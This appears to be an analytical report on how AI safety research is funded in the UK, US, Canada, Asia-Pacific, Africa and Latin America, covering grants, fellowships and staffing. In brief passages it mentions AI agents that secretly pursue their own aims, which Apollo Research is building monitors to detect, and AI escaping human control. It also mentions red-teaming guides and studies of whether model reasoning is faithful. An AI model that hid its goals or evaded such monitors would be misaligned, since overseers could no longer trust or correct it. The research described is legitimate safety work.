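The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant with several colleagues. They use mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people who pursue their own interests produce the result the designer wants. A well-known example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate what the object is worth to them. Information design is similar, except that the designer chooses what participants know instead of what they can win.

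The project applies these tools to the rules and institutions around AI systems. One part models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. Another part, on "memory design", draws on the fact that developers can build an AI system that forgets an interview, which is impossible with a human witness. A company might ask such a system the same question twice, with the system keeping no memory of its first answer, and look for inconsistencies. The economists hope to find ways of shaping behaviour that would be impossible with human participants.

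Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli work on how developers train AI models. Training relies on an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Many sets of numbers can give good results, and developers can't easily predict which set the optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment because two models that perform equally well in training may behave differently afterwards.

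An ordinary optimiser works something like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in whichever hollow it reaches. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball loses no energy to friction. Its movements follow a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate where it is likely to spend its time. The project will test the method at a larger scale and examine whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards complex but aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

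In both projects, the researchers keep their tools and apply them to a new problem. This is probably the easiest way for an established scientist to enter AI safety, and it can bring in methods that few people in the field know. It also makes the grant's effect hard to judge. Energy Conserving Descent existed before the award and could interest anyone who trains AI models, whether or not they care about safety. The project's alignment work is the test of steering, so the grant's value to AI safety depends largely on how seriously the team pursues that test.

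AISI also funded a project by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's purpose was already to build safer AI, so the project needed no change of direction. In LawZero's design, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though it is unclear whether the board influences awards.

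### The missing second round and the new £120 million

When the government announced the 60 awards, it promised that a second round would open in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

The change matters most to researchers whom the first round had nearly persuaded to enter the field. More than 700 teams had applied without winning a grant. Some presumably planned to improve their proposals for the next round, and other researchers may have first heard of the subject when the awards were announced. Outsiders have less reason to learn a new field if they cannot tell when, or whether, its main funder will hold another competition.

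In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems, research and the development of technical standards. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the sum. Research could include grants to universities, but the description better fits the work of AISI's own staff, so the £120 million should not be counted as money for open calls unless the institute announces some.

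### Twenty small grants and one large programme

AISI's first grant scheme, the systemic safety grants, was much smaller. It offered up to £200,000 for projects on protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports over 300 applications, from which more than 150 external reviewers chose 82. An expert panel assessed these, and AISI selected 20. The success rate was at most about 6.7%, slightly lower than the Alignment Project's, and the grants were less than half the size of that project's average grant.

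The 20 grants cost at most £4 million in total and cover a wide range of subjects. The UK's Health and Safety Executive is working with a partner on AI in hazardous industries. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London studies safety in workplaces that use AI. At Oxford, Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang are applying Chang's philosophical account of hard choices to the decisions of AI systems. Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A machine that ranks its options by a single score can't represent such a choice.

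Funders use small awards of this kind to explore new ideas. If most of the 20 projects lead nowhere, AISI will have lost little money and may still have found a few subjects that deserve more. It will then need to keep funding those subjects, because 12 months is rarely long enough to turn a new idea into an established line of research.

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA appoints programme directors, who choose an approach and assemble teams to pursue it. This programme aims to produce mathematical evidence that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting. Its teams need a world model that describes the setting, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof certificate, which a computer can check quickly, that the system meets the specification.

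One possible use is a power grid controller. The world model would describe how demand, weather and faulty equipment affect the grid. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in any year to stay below 0.1%. If the certificate passed the check and the world model was accurate, operators would know that the controller met this limit. They would not have to understand how the controller worked.

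ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 teams that worked on the theory, at universities including Edinburgh, Oxford, York and Pisa. At least seven of these projects have closed. ARIA gave the teams the common task of defining the languages in which people, and later AI systems, will write the models, specifications and certificates. It wanted a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Many of the researchers specialise in abstract mathematics or the theory of programming languages, and an open call on AI safety might never have reached them. Unlike the Alignment Project, ARIA also funded independent researchers, including David Corfield and Matteo Capucci.

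This kind of coordination suits a project whose parts have to fit together. A proof certificate is of little use if the team building the checker cannot read it, and twenty unconnected grants would probably not produce a common language.

The disadvantage is that the whole budget depends on one approach. Suppose ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success. Backing one gives a funder a 10% chance of success, while backing all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Backing all ten is better only if a tenth of the budget is enough for each approach, which is probably not the case for a set of tools as elaborate as ARIA's. The UK has funded both kinds of programme, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about which approach will work.

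### Calls in the United States

American funders have mostly used open calls. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million, slightly more than the Alignment Project later raised. Applicants began with a statement of no more than 300 words, so newcomers could find out with little effort whether the funder was interested. The detailed list of areas gave applicants more guidance than AISI's two questions, but it also reflected the funder's view of which problems were worth studying.

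In the same month, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. The average grant was about $370,000, enough for an academic to employ one or two researchers for a couple of years.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, had started earlier. In 2023 it announced the $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. NSF asked researchers to show that an entire learning system, such as a self-driving car, is safe, since a car can be dangerous even if each component passes its own tests. It awarded $10.9 million in the first round and held a second competition in 2024, the last that the original call provided for. For those two rounds, American academics could apply for AI safety funding through the ordinary grant system they know best.

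AI companies also back the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. One recipient, the non-profit Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, using only what can be observed from outside the model. Another, the California Institute of Technology, is working on ways to detect dangerous proteins that imitate known ones. The Caltech project shows how a call can draw on scientists whose main expertise is in biology.

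Average grants have grown considerably since 2015. The table converts British sums at $1.33 to the pound.

| Call | Total | Awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | 37 | About $190,000 |
| Systemic safety grants | Up to $5.3 million | 20 | Up to $267,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | 27 | About $370,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | 11 | At least $455,000 |
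| Alignment Project, first round | About $36 million | 60 | About $600,000 |

### Temporary posts and relabelled research

Most of the money in a research grant pays for staff, whose jobs usually end when the grant does. If a postdoctoral researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, a 12-month systemic safety grant of £200,000 can fund two. Both will have to start looking for their next job about halfway through. Twelve months is also too short to support a doctorate.

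One of these grants went to Yali Du of King's College London and apparently pays for Richard Willis's postdoctoral post. This helped keep a trained researcher in the field, but he will need other funding to stay.

The Alignment Project could create the same problem on a larger scale. If each researcher cost £100,000 a year and projects lasted two years, £27 million would employ about 135 people. Many of them would need new jobs at about the same time because AISI made the awards together. Regular calls would spread out the projects' end dates and let successful teams apply again.

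Evidence from biomedicine suggests that even short funding interruptions do damage. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues studied people who worked on NIH grants that were renewed at least 30 days late. In laboratories that depended on a single major grant, an interruption made staff about three percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States, and students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most. AI researchers can easily find other work during a funding gap, but that work may have nothing to do with safety.

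Relabelling is harder to detect than a lost post. Researchers are much more likely to apply when a call is close to their existing work, so a broad subject list will attract many people who can meet it by changing the introduction to an existing proposal. AISI's Challenge Fund tried to exclude such proposals by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but only the applicants know whether this is true, and they have a strong reason to say it is.

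Funders could compare each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, as Myers did. But an algorithm that compares topics might classify new vocabulary as new research. A statistician who has always studied unusual data could start writing about "misaligned behaviour" and appear to have changed field. Reviewers would have to check whether the experiments and proofs had changed too, which takes more time and expertise.

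Another way to check the grants' effect is to follow up the Alignment Project's rejected finalists. AISI turned down 41 of the 101 teams it shortlisted, all of which had written full proposals with a sponsor's help. If most of the rejected teams have carried out their projects anyway by 2028, the grants probably paid for much work that would have happened without them. If most have gone back to their old subjects, the grants probably changed what the winners studied.

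## National programmes in Canada and the Asia-Pacific

National programmes usually last longer than open calls, which can end after a single competition, as the Alignment Project may have done. A government gives an institute or charity several years of money and asks it to build a community of researchers within the country. The organisation can hold several calls, choose new subjects once it has seen who applies, and offer a larger grant to a team that did well with a small one. It also gets to know the researchers, which should help it tell new work from relabelled existing work. The drawbacks are that the government relies heavily on one organisation's judgment and that most of the money stays in the country even if better proposals would come from abroad.

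### How Canada divides the work

The Canadian government promised C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) that November. It split the research between two organisations (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The National Research Council, a federal agency, works on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, received C$27 million to fund researchers across the country. The federal industry department leads the institute, which has no regulatory powers.

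CIFAR already ran Canada's programme of AI research chairs and worked closely with Mila in Montréal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, the country's national AI institutes. It therefore knew most of the likely supervisors, and its first call closed less than four months after the funding agreement began.

The agreement runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists both scientific knowledge and the "development and retention of highly-qualified personnel" among the agreement's expected results. Canada is therefore explicitly paying for research capacity, although the published record includes no target for the number of people trained.

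Researchers propose the projects in CIFAR's stream, but CIFAR says the stream supports "priorities identified by CAISI". An 11-member research council advises on how to run it. The council's members come mainly from the national institutes and the National Research Council, and it took its first list of subjects from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio leads.

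The programme's co-directors are Catherine Régis, who specialises in health law, and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that they planned to start with current and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, bias and loss of privacy, and turn later to the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. The UK's Alignment Project would therefore have been a more natural funder for a researcher studying misaligned AI, at least in 2025.

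### Ten one-year grants

CIFAR announced its first ten Catalyst Grants in June 2025. Each provides C$100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The ten grants could support at most 20 postdoctoral researchers. A team with two would have C$50,000 for each and nothing left for computing or equipment, so it would probably need other funding.

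All ten teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a professor whose research CIFAR already funded. The postdoctoral researchers therefore had experienced supervisors from the start. It also means the first call mostly paid for more time from researchers CIFAR already knew. Some were already committed to safety research, including Bengio, whose project trains AI to find the hidden reasons behind what people and AI systems say. The grant's effect is easier to see where a researcher brought expertise from another field.

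Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing a safety system for self-driving chemistry laboratories, where AI chooses experiments and machines carry them out. An AI that misjudges a reaction could start a fire before anyone notices. The design borrows from aviation and has three parts: a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a group of AI agents that oversee the laboratory, and a digital twin, which is a computer model that tracks conditions in the real room. If the twin predicted 40°C and a sensor measured 70°C, the system could stop the experiment, and investigators could use the recorder to find out what went wrong.

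Another grant paid for CIPHER, a tool to detect foreign interference in politics. It combines the judgment of human experts with an AI model that handles several kinds of data. The tool was still in development in January 2026, and its developers plan to give it to civil society organisations around the world. Amii names James Benoit, a postdoctoral fellow, among the leaders of its Catalyst projects, so at least one junior researcher has had a prominent role in the programme.

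### Two networks with a product to deliver

CIFAR's Solution Networks are teams that receive larger grants and must build something usable. The first two each have six members and C$700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). They are far smaller than ELSA and have much narrower aims.

One network is developing a free, open-source tool to help courts spot evidence and documents that AI has fabricated. Ebrahim Bagheri, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, leads the network with Maura Grossman, who works in both computing and law. Grossman wants a tool that can identify when its results are uncertain. A judge who saw only the word "fake" could easily reject genuine evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exhibits are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine exhibits. It will flag 18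 fakes and 49 genuine exhibits, so nearly three-quarters of the exhibits it flags will be genuine.

The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, so platforms that use them may censor harmless messages. The team is building the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin. Three of its six members work at Nigerian universities, and a citizen network in Nigeria will help check the data and models. The International Development Research Centre, which funds research in developing countries for the Canadian government, pays part of the cost.

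Most of the money in such a network probably goes to researchers who already have posts. In its general call for Solution Networks, CIFAR offers C$60,000 a year to each of two co-directors, C$25,000 to each of up to four members and up to C$60,000 for shared costs, for a maximum of C$280,000 a year. The safety networks get C$350,000, and if they divide it similarly, few members will have enough to hire a full-time researcher.

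### What the 2025 total means

CIFAR reported C$2.4 million for 12 projects in its first year, which matches its announcements of C$1 million for the ten Catalyst Grants and C$1.4 million for the two networks. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) describes this money as both awarded and deployed, but if CIFAR paid each grant evenly from the day it was announced, only about C$650,000 would have reached researchers by the end of December. The C$2.4 million also seems to include the development centre's contribution to the Pidgin network.

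Davidson also reports that the programme involved more than 55 experts. The announcements of the 12 projects name 27 different researchers, including Bagheri, who appears in both a Catalyst project and a network. The rest of the experts may be postdoctoral researchers, advisers or staff at the national institutes. Most of the 27 were already professors, so the number of new researchers must be much smaller than 55.

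Some of the early results come from the national institutes. The Vector Institute tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, and Mila set up a studio to study the risks of companion chatbots and develop protections for vulnerable users. Neither project is among the ten grants and two networks, so the C$2.4 million may not be all that the programme spent for the year.

### A wider range of researchers in 2026

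In February 2026 CIFAR added four projects through the Alignment Project, to which Canada had promised C$1 million. Brooks reports that each gets C$165,000 for a year and may get a second year of funding. C$165,000 is about £90,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's estimated average grant, at the exchange rate in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's announcement of the promise, *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025). The first year will cost C$660,000, which leaves enough of the C$1 million to extend only two of the projects.

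Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, leads one of the four. She wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing would miss them. If a language model fails on one prompt in a million, a tester needs about 3 million ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Statisticians have standard tools for this problem, though few people use them to test language models. One is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately chooses risky prompts and then corrects for having done so:

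Failure rate = average over the test prompts of F(x) × u(x)/t(x)

Suppose a model fails only on one unusual kind of prompt, which makes up one in 10,000 prompts in ordinary use, and it fails on 1% of these. A test of 10,000 such prompts would find about 100 failures. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by 1/10,000 gives the correct overall rate of one in a million, with a small fraction of the testing that ordinary prompts would require. This method underestimates the danger if the model also fails on prompts that the tester did not think to include.

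CIFAR's second set of Catalyst projects followed in March. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, lists eight projects, which draw on economics, psychology, sociology and Indigenous governance. Only two of the teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, compared with all ten the year before. A second call lets a programme correct the first, and with this one CIFAR reached many researchers outside its usual circle.

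Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo, with Rohit Lamba of Cornell, are applying mechanism design to the question of whose values an AI model should follow. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, but this doesn't show how strongly they feel. The team plans to use techniques such as quadratic voting, in which v votes on an issue cost v² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four issues. The rising price discourages exaggeration, although a group that coordinates its votes can still gain an advantage. The project also studies resistance to manipulation.

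Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is studying how a chatbot's apparent empathy affects patients' trust. His team will run large experiments to find out which features make people trust the chatbot too much, and when that excess trust makes medical decisions worse.

These awards brought the programme to 24 projects and a little over C$4 million. By then, nearly a third of the agreement's term had passed, and the awards amounted to about 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million. CIFAR may also have committed other money to the national institutes and to running costs. But if the awards are most of its spending, it will have to make grants much faster, or make much larger ones, to use the money by 2029.

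### How Asia-Pacific governments set up their institutes

Other governments have also built on organisations they already had. The table shows how six of them began.

| Country | Start | Host | Structure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | A small institute that works with many ministries |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | An existing university centre with a new national role |
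| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | A state research institute with a consortium of 24 organisations |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | A central hub with partner universities and institutes |
| China | February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | An association of existing universities and laboratories |
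| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A government institute with A$29.9 million |

India's structure is the most similar to Canada's, because most of the research takes place at partner institutions. The IndiaAI Mission selected eight projects in October 2024. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, was on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Others dealt with bias, privacy and the auditing of algorithms. The government approved the mission in 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, of which about ₹20 crore ($2.4 million), or 0.2%, was for safe and trusted AI. Most of the rest was for computing, start-ups and other ways to expand the use of AI.

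Singapore chose an existing university centre as its AI safety institute. It had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on digital trust, which includes privacy technology. The centre's staff can supervise students and hire researchers without a separate grant to another institution. The S$50 million predates the centre's role as a safety institute, so it would be wrong to count it all as AI safety funding.

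Japan's AI safety institute began mainly as a coordinator and a source of technical guidance. In its first year it published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. South Korea placed its institute inside a large state laboratory that employs its own researchers, and used a consortium to bring in companies and universities. Both arrangements give a government direct access to expertise, but they produce fewer new research supervisors than university posts do.

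China's association represents institutions including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. Its members employ the researchers and carry out the research. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation specialising in AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of the most capable models. The association makes it easier for foreign institutes to find Chinese counterparts, but joint work depends on the budgets and priorities of individual members.

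Australia's institute has also helped to fund the Alignment Project. Joining another country's funding call lets a new institute support outside research quickly, because it does not need its own reviewers. However, the money may do little for capacity at home unless the institute reserves places for researchers from its own country, as Canada did with its four projects.

### Posts and changing priorities

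Canada funds its lasting AI research posts from the general AI budget, and its safety grants have created only temporary ones. In May 2026 the government and CIFAR announced C$24 million for 42 new and renewed AI Chairs, or about C$570,000 each, nearly six times the size of a Catalyst Grant. There are now 143 chairs, according to CIFAR (2026), and the programme helps them train graduate students and postdoctoral researchers over many years. The chairs work in fields ranging from health care to energy, so only some will supervise safety research. Two months before the announcement, one of the new chairs, Serena Wang of the University of British Columbia, had joined a Catalyst project on how to certify AI for professional jobs.

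The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised roughly 70 more of these appointments and another C$50 million for CAISI, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The new money matches the institute's original budget. Mondaq's *Canada’s AI For All Strategy* says it will support technical research, model evaluations and the monitoring of new risks. The government may well do the evaluations and monitoring itself, so CIFAR's researchers cannot count on receiving the same share as before.

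The institute has survived one apparent change of priorities. In June 2025 CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that the government planned to emphasise AI's economic potential at the G7 summit it was about to host. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has a similar emphasis. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, and treats public trust as a condition for this. Papernot had made the same argument in 2025, calling safety a prerequisite for adoption. This argument has helped protect the institute's budget, but it favours research that reassures users over research that might give the government reasons to slow adoption.

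Security has become another justification. In October 2026 Canada and the UK renewed their partnership under the name of AI security and agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). In December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems, AI minister Evan Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence. The government chose the subject, and the sum equals 20 Catalyst Grants. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the money will help researchers understand such attacks and make AI agents more secure.

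Ministers can redirect an institute inside a government department fairly easily. CIFAR has more protection because it is a separate organisation with a signed agreement, and Singapore's centre has some because it belongs to a university. But CIFAR's protection lasts only until March 2029, about six months before a four-year doctorate begun in autumn 2025 would end, so CIFAR could not have promised the student full funding from this agreement. One-year postdoctoral posts fit within this period much more easily.

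## Networks in Africa and Latin America

Canada and Singapore built their programmes around professors who could already supervise AI research. Most countries in Africa and Latin America have few people who can supervise AI safety research, and few posts for anyone they train. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa says much of the research is concentrated in a small number of American and European institutions. Students in Nairobi or Bogotá can apply to fellowships in Berkeley or London, but they will need a visa and must leave home for months. If they stay home, they may only meet their mentors online.

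*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes several of these obstacles. Gelves, a political scientist, organised one of the 17 sites of the hackathon, a weekend research contest run by the non-profit Apart Research. He had 179 applicants, and 33 people came. He obtained no computing credits, so participants paid for their own GPU time. The strongest technical mentors took part online. The weekend cost about $3,430. The contest received 216 entries worldwide and awarded 13 prizes and honourable mentions. Teams at the Bogotá site won four of these, but two were regional prizes for which they competed only with other Latin Americans.

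Gelves concluded that the main constraint was organisers' unpaid time, not talent or money. He was also asking for funding to do the work full time, and a shortage of organisers' time is largely a shortage of money for salaries. But organisers in Buenos Aires have the same difficulty.

### Two older African networks

African machine-learning researchers were short of teachers and contacts. In 2017 a group of them, some at African universities and some at companies abroad, held the first Deep Learning Indaba in Johannesburg. The Indaba is an annual school with lectures, practical sessions and presentations of students' research. Later host countries include Kenya, Tunisia, Ghana, Senegal and Rwanda. From 2018, local organisers also ran smaller events called IndabaX in their own countries, so students did not have to wait for the main school or travel to it.

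Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, grew out of the same community in 2019. Its volunteers wanted machine translation for African languages, most of which had very little suitable data. Some volunteers collected or translated text, others trained models with shared code, and speakers of each language judged the results. In 2020, Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors described the method, which had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, about a third of them with human evaluation. People without formal research training contributed and became authors.

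Both networks probably lasted because they did not depend on one host or a few senior supervisors. A local group could organise an IndabaX on a small budget, and a Masakhane volunteer could finish useful work without a laboratory. Members' skills were also valuable to banks, telephone companies and other employers outside research. AI safety networks can copy the local events and shared authorship, but AI safety specialists will find far fewer local employers.

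### Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa, founded by Leo Hyams, ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026 on cooperative AI, or how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the fellowship and oversaw the research, and the University of Cape Town was a partner. Two philanthropic funds also contributed.

The organisers planned to spend about $20,500 per fellow, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the donation website Manifund. This included about $9,400 (46%) for stipends and $410 (2%) for computing. MATS gave each of its summer fellows $12,000 for computing. The cloud company Lambda donated GPU time to the Cape Town fellows, which must have made up some of the difference.

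More than 1,000 people applied for the Cooperative AI fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the organisers accepted about one in 100, a much lower rate than at MATS. Money was evidently the limit, since the organisers had wanted 12 to 15 fellows but ended up with ten. Only two of the fellows' eight countries, South Africa and Sudan, are in Africa, so two to four of the ten fellows were from African countries. At the planned price, the fellowship cost roughly $205,000, or $51,000 to $103,000 per African fellow.

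This would be expensive if the only aim were to train Africans, but the organisers also wanted to connect Cape Town with an international group of researchers and offer a place to people who cannot easily get British or American visas. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, announced a second international fellowship in Cape Town for November 2026 to February 2027.

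The eight mentors the foundation names work at universities and companies such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, and none is at an African institution. Fellows also had research managers on site, including Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. If people like Formanek gain supervisory experience this way and stay, later cohorts will depend less on mentors abroad.

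The fellows presented their projects to more than 80 guests, but the organisation has had little time to follow their careers. The same appeal for donations describes its work before the fellowship. Hyams reported that he had helped at least ten people make major career decisions to move into AI safety, including a MATS fellow and people who wrote conference papers. Two introductory courses had more than 100 participants each.

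### Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, started with courses and monthly social events. Its community then set up AISAR, a six-month research fellowship at the University of Buenos Aires. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the fellowship. Unlike the Cape Town fellowship, AISAR was to pair students with established researchers at the university. The mentors therefore live in the same city as the students, and supervising AISAR projects may interest some of them in AI safety.

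AISAR had six scholars in the second half of 2025, and the organisers planned for 15 in the next edition. According to BAISH, scholars work 20 hours a week for $600 a month, plus a computing budget. This is about $7 an hour, compared with $37 for a MATS fellow at the winter 2027 rate. Stipends for six scholars would come to $21,600, leaving most of the grant for computing and other costs. Part-time work lets students stay enrolled at university, but such a low stipend excludes people who need a full income.

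Researchers connected with the hub have published work on mainstream AI safety topics. A paper by Austin Meek, Eitan Sprejer and colleagues measures how much people can learn from the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, including whether that reasoning reflects what influenced the answer. Joaquín Machulsky wrote a master's thesis on debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Both appeared in October 2025, while the first AISAR scholars were still at work, so they are better evidence of the community's ability than of the fellowship's effect.

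Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, another appeal for donations, credits the hub with helping five members, including its own directors, into full-time AI safety roles. It also counts 20 placements in outside fellowships and courses. No independent evaluator has checked how much the hub contributed to these roles and placements. Sixteen volunteers run the hub, and its existing grants cannot pay salaries. The organisers asked for $27,000 to fund one and a half posts for six months, at $3,000 a month for full-time work.

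### The ILINA Program, Condor Camp and the university hub

The ILINA Program, coordinated by the Kenyan-trained lawyer Cecil Abungu, recruits from across Africa and trains participants before they do research. According to ILINA's 2024 call for applications, undergraduates and recent graduates could attend a seminar from June to August and a fellowship from September to November. The programme now wants to pay its junior fellows $12,000 each, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* shows the appeal $79,950 short of its goal, enough to cover six stipends and some travel. Abungu reports that former participants have joined leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but this has not been independently verified.

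Condor Camp began with short residential courses for Brazilian students and has collected more follow-up data than most. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* (2024) records another of $652,465. The organisers surveyed two cohorts 6 and 12 months after their camps, and 70% replied. Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp* reports that 4% were in AI safety positions, including at least one part-time SPAR fellow, and 25% were working on community building. People who had left the subject were probably less likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

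In November 2024 Condor held a camp for 24 people in South Africa at a cost of about $61,000, or $2,500 each. Participants founded AI safety groups at two universities. Eight applied for entry-level positions and two reached the later stages. Over the week, the number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to a career in the field fell from 15 to 8. The number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, apparently because some of them learned at the camp how few paid positions there were.

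The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has a more stable base than these programmes because it belongs to a university. The University of Cape Town launched it in September 2025 and leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. The Hub is the twelfth African university laboratory in a programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funds with the British government, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. IDRC has not announced a separate budget for the Hub, but its *AI4D-FCDO Labs* lists C$1 million over four years for a laboratory in the same programme at the University of Rwanda.

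The Hub plans taught courses in AI safety, workshops on testing AI systems, and 20 student research places. According to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*, 15 of these places are for honours students (honours in South Africa is a postgraduate year after the first degree), four are for master's students and one is for a doctoral student. Honours courses can introduce many people to the subject, but one doctoral place will add at most one potential supervisor, some years from now. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications and training for more than 20 researchers, figures that seem to be targets.

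### Existing research or local harms

Organisers disagree about what trainees should study. Some think trainees should join existing research on catastrophic risks. If an AI system escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon, Africans and Latin Americans would suffer too, and no country could protect itself alone. Newcomers who work on established questions can also learn from experienced mentors, publish for an existing readership and compete for jobs. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* took this approach. Its topics included AI-assisted biological attacks and how to make governments in the global South more concerned about existential risks.

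Akash Kundu's project in Cape Town, on similarity-based cooperation, is an example of research that needs no local knowledge. Suppose two AI agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5. If agents cooperate only with partners that resemble them, and an agent that tries to cheat is recognised and cheated in return with probability q, cheating earns 5 − 4q points on average. Cooperating therefore earns more whenever q is above one half. This result doesn't depend on where the researcher works.

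Others start from harms that people in their region already experience. They argue that researchers elsewhere will overlook these harms, or lack the languages and contacts to study them, and that Africans who adopt a foreign agenda let foreigners set its priorities. Jonathan Shock, the interim director of the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, described the African Hub's aim as ensuring that global AI debates represent Africa's priorities, according to the university's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a fellowship based on this view. The four fellows, who must have or be working towards a doctorate from a southern African university, help develop the organisation's own framework for studying just AI.

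The Hub's early research also takes this approach. Its staff meet community organisations to record and classify the harms AI causes women and girls, such as fabricated images (Global Center on AI Governance, *GCG Annual Report*, 2026). In Bogotá, one winning team compiled a dataset of attacks in which Colombian armed groups used modified commercial drones. Outsiders would have struggled to do either project well. But many AI safety funders and employers would not count this research as AI safety, so it may be harder to turn into a career in the field.

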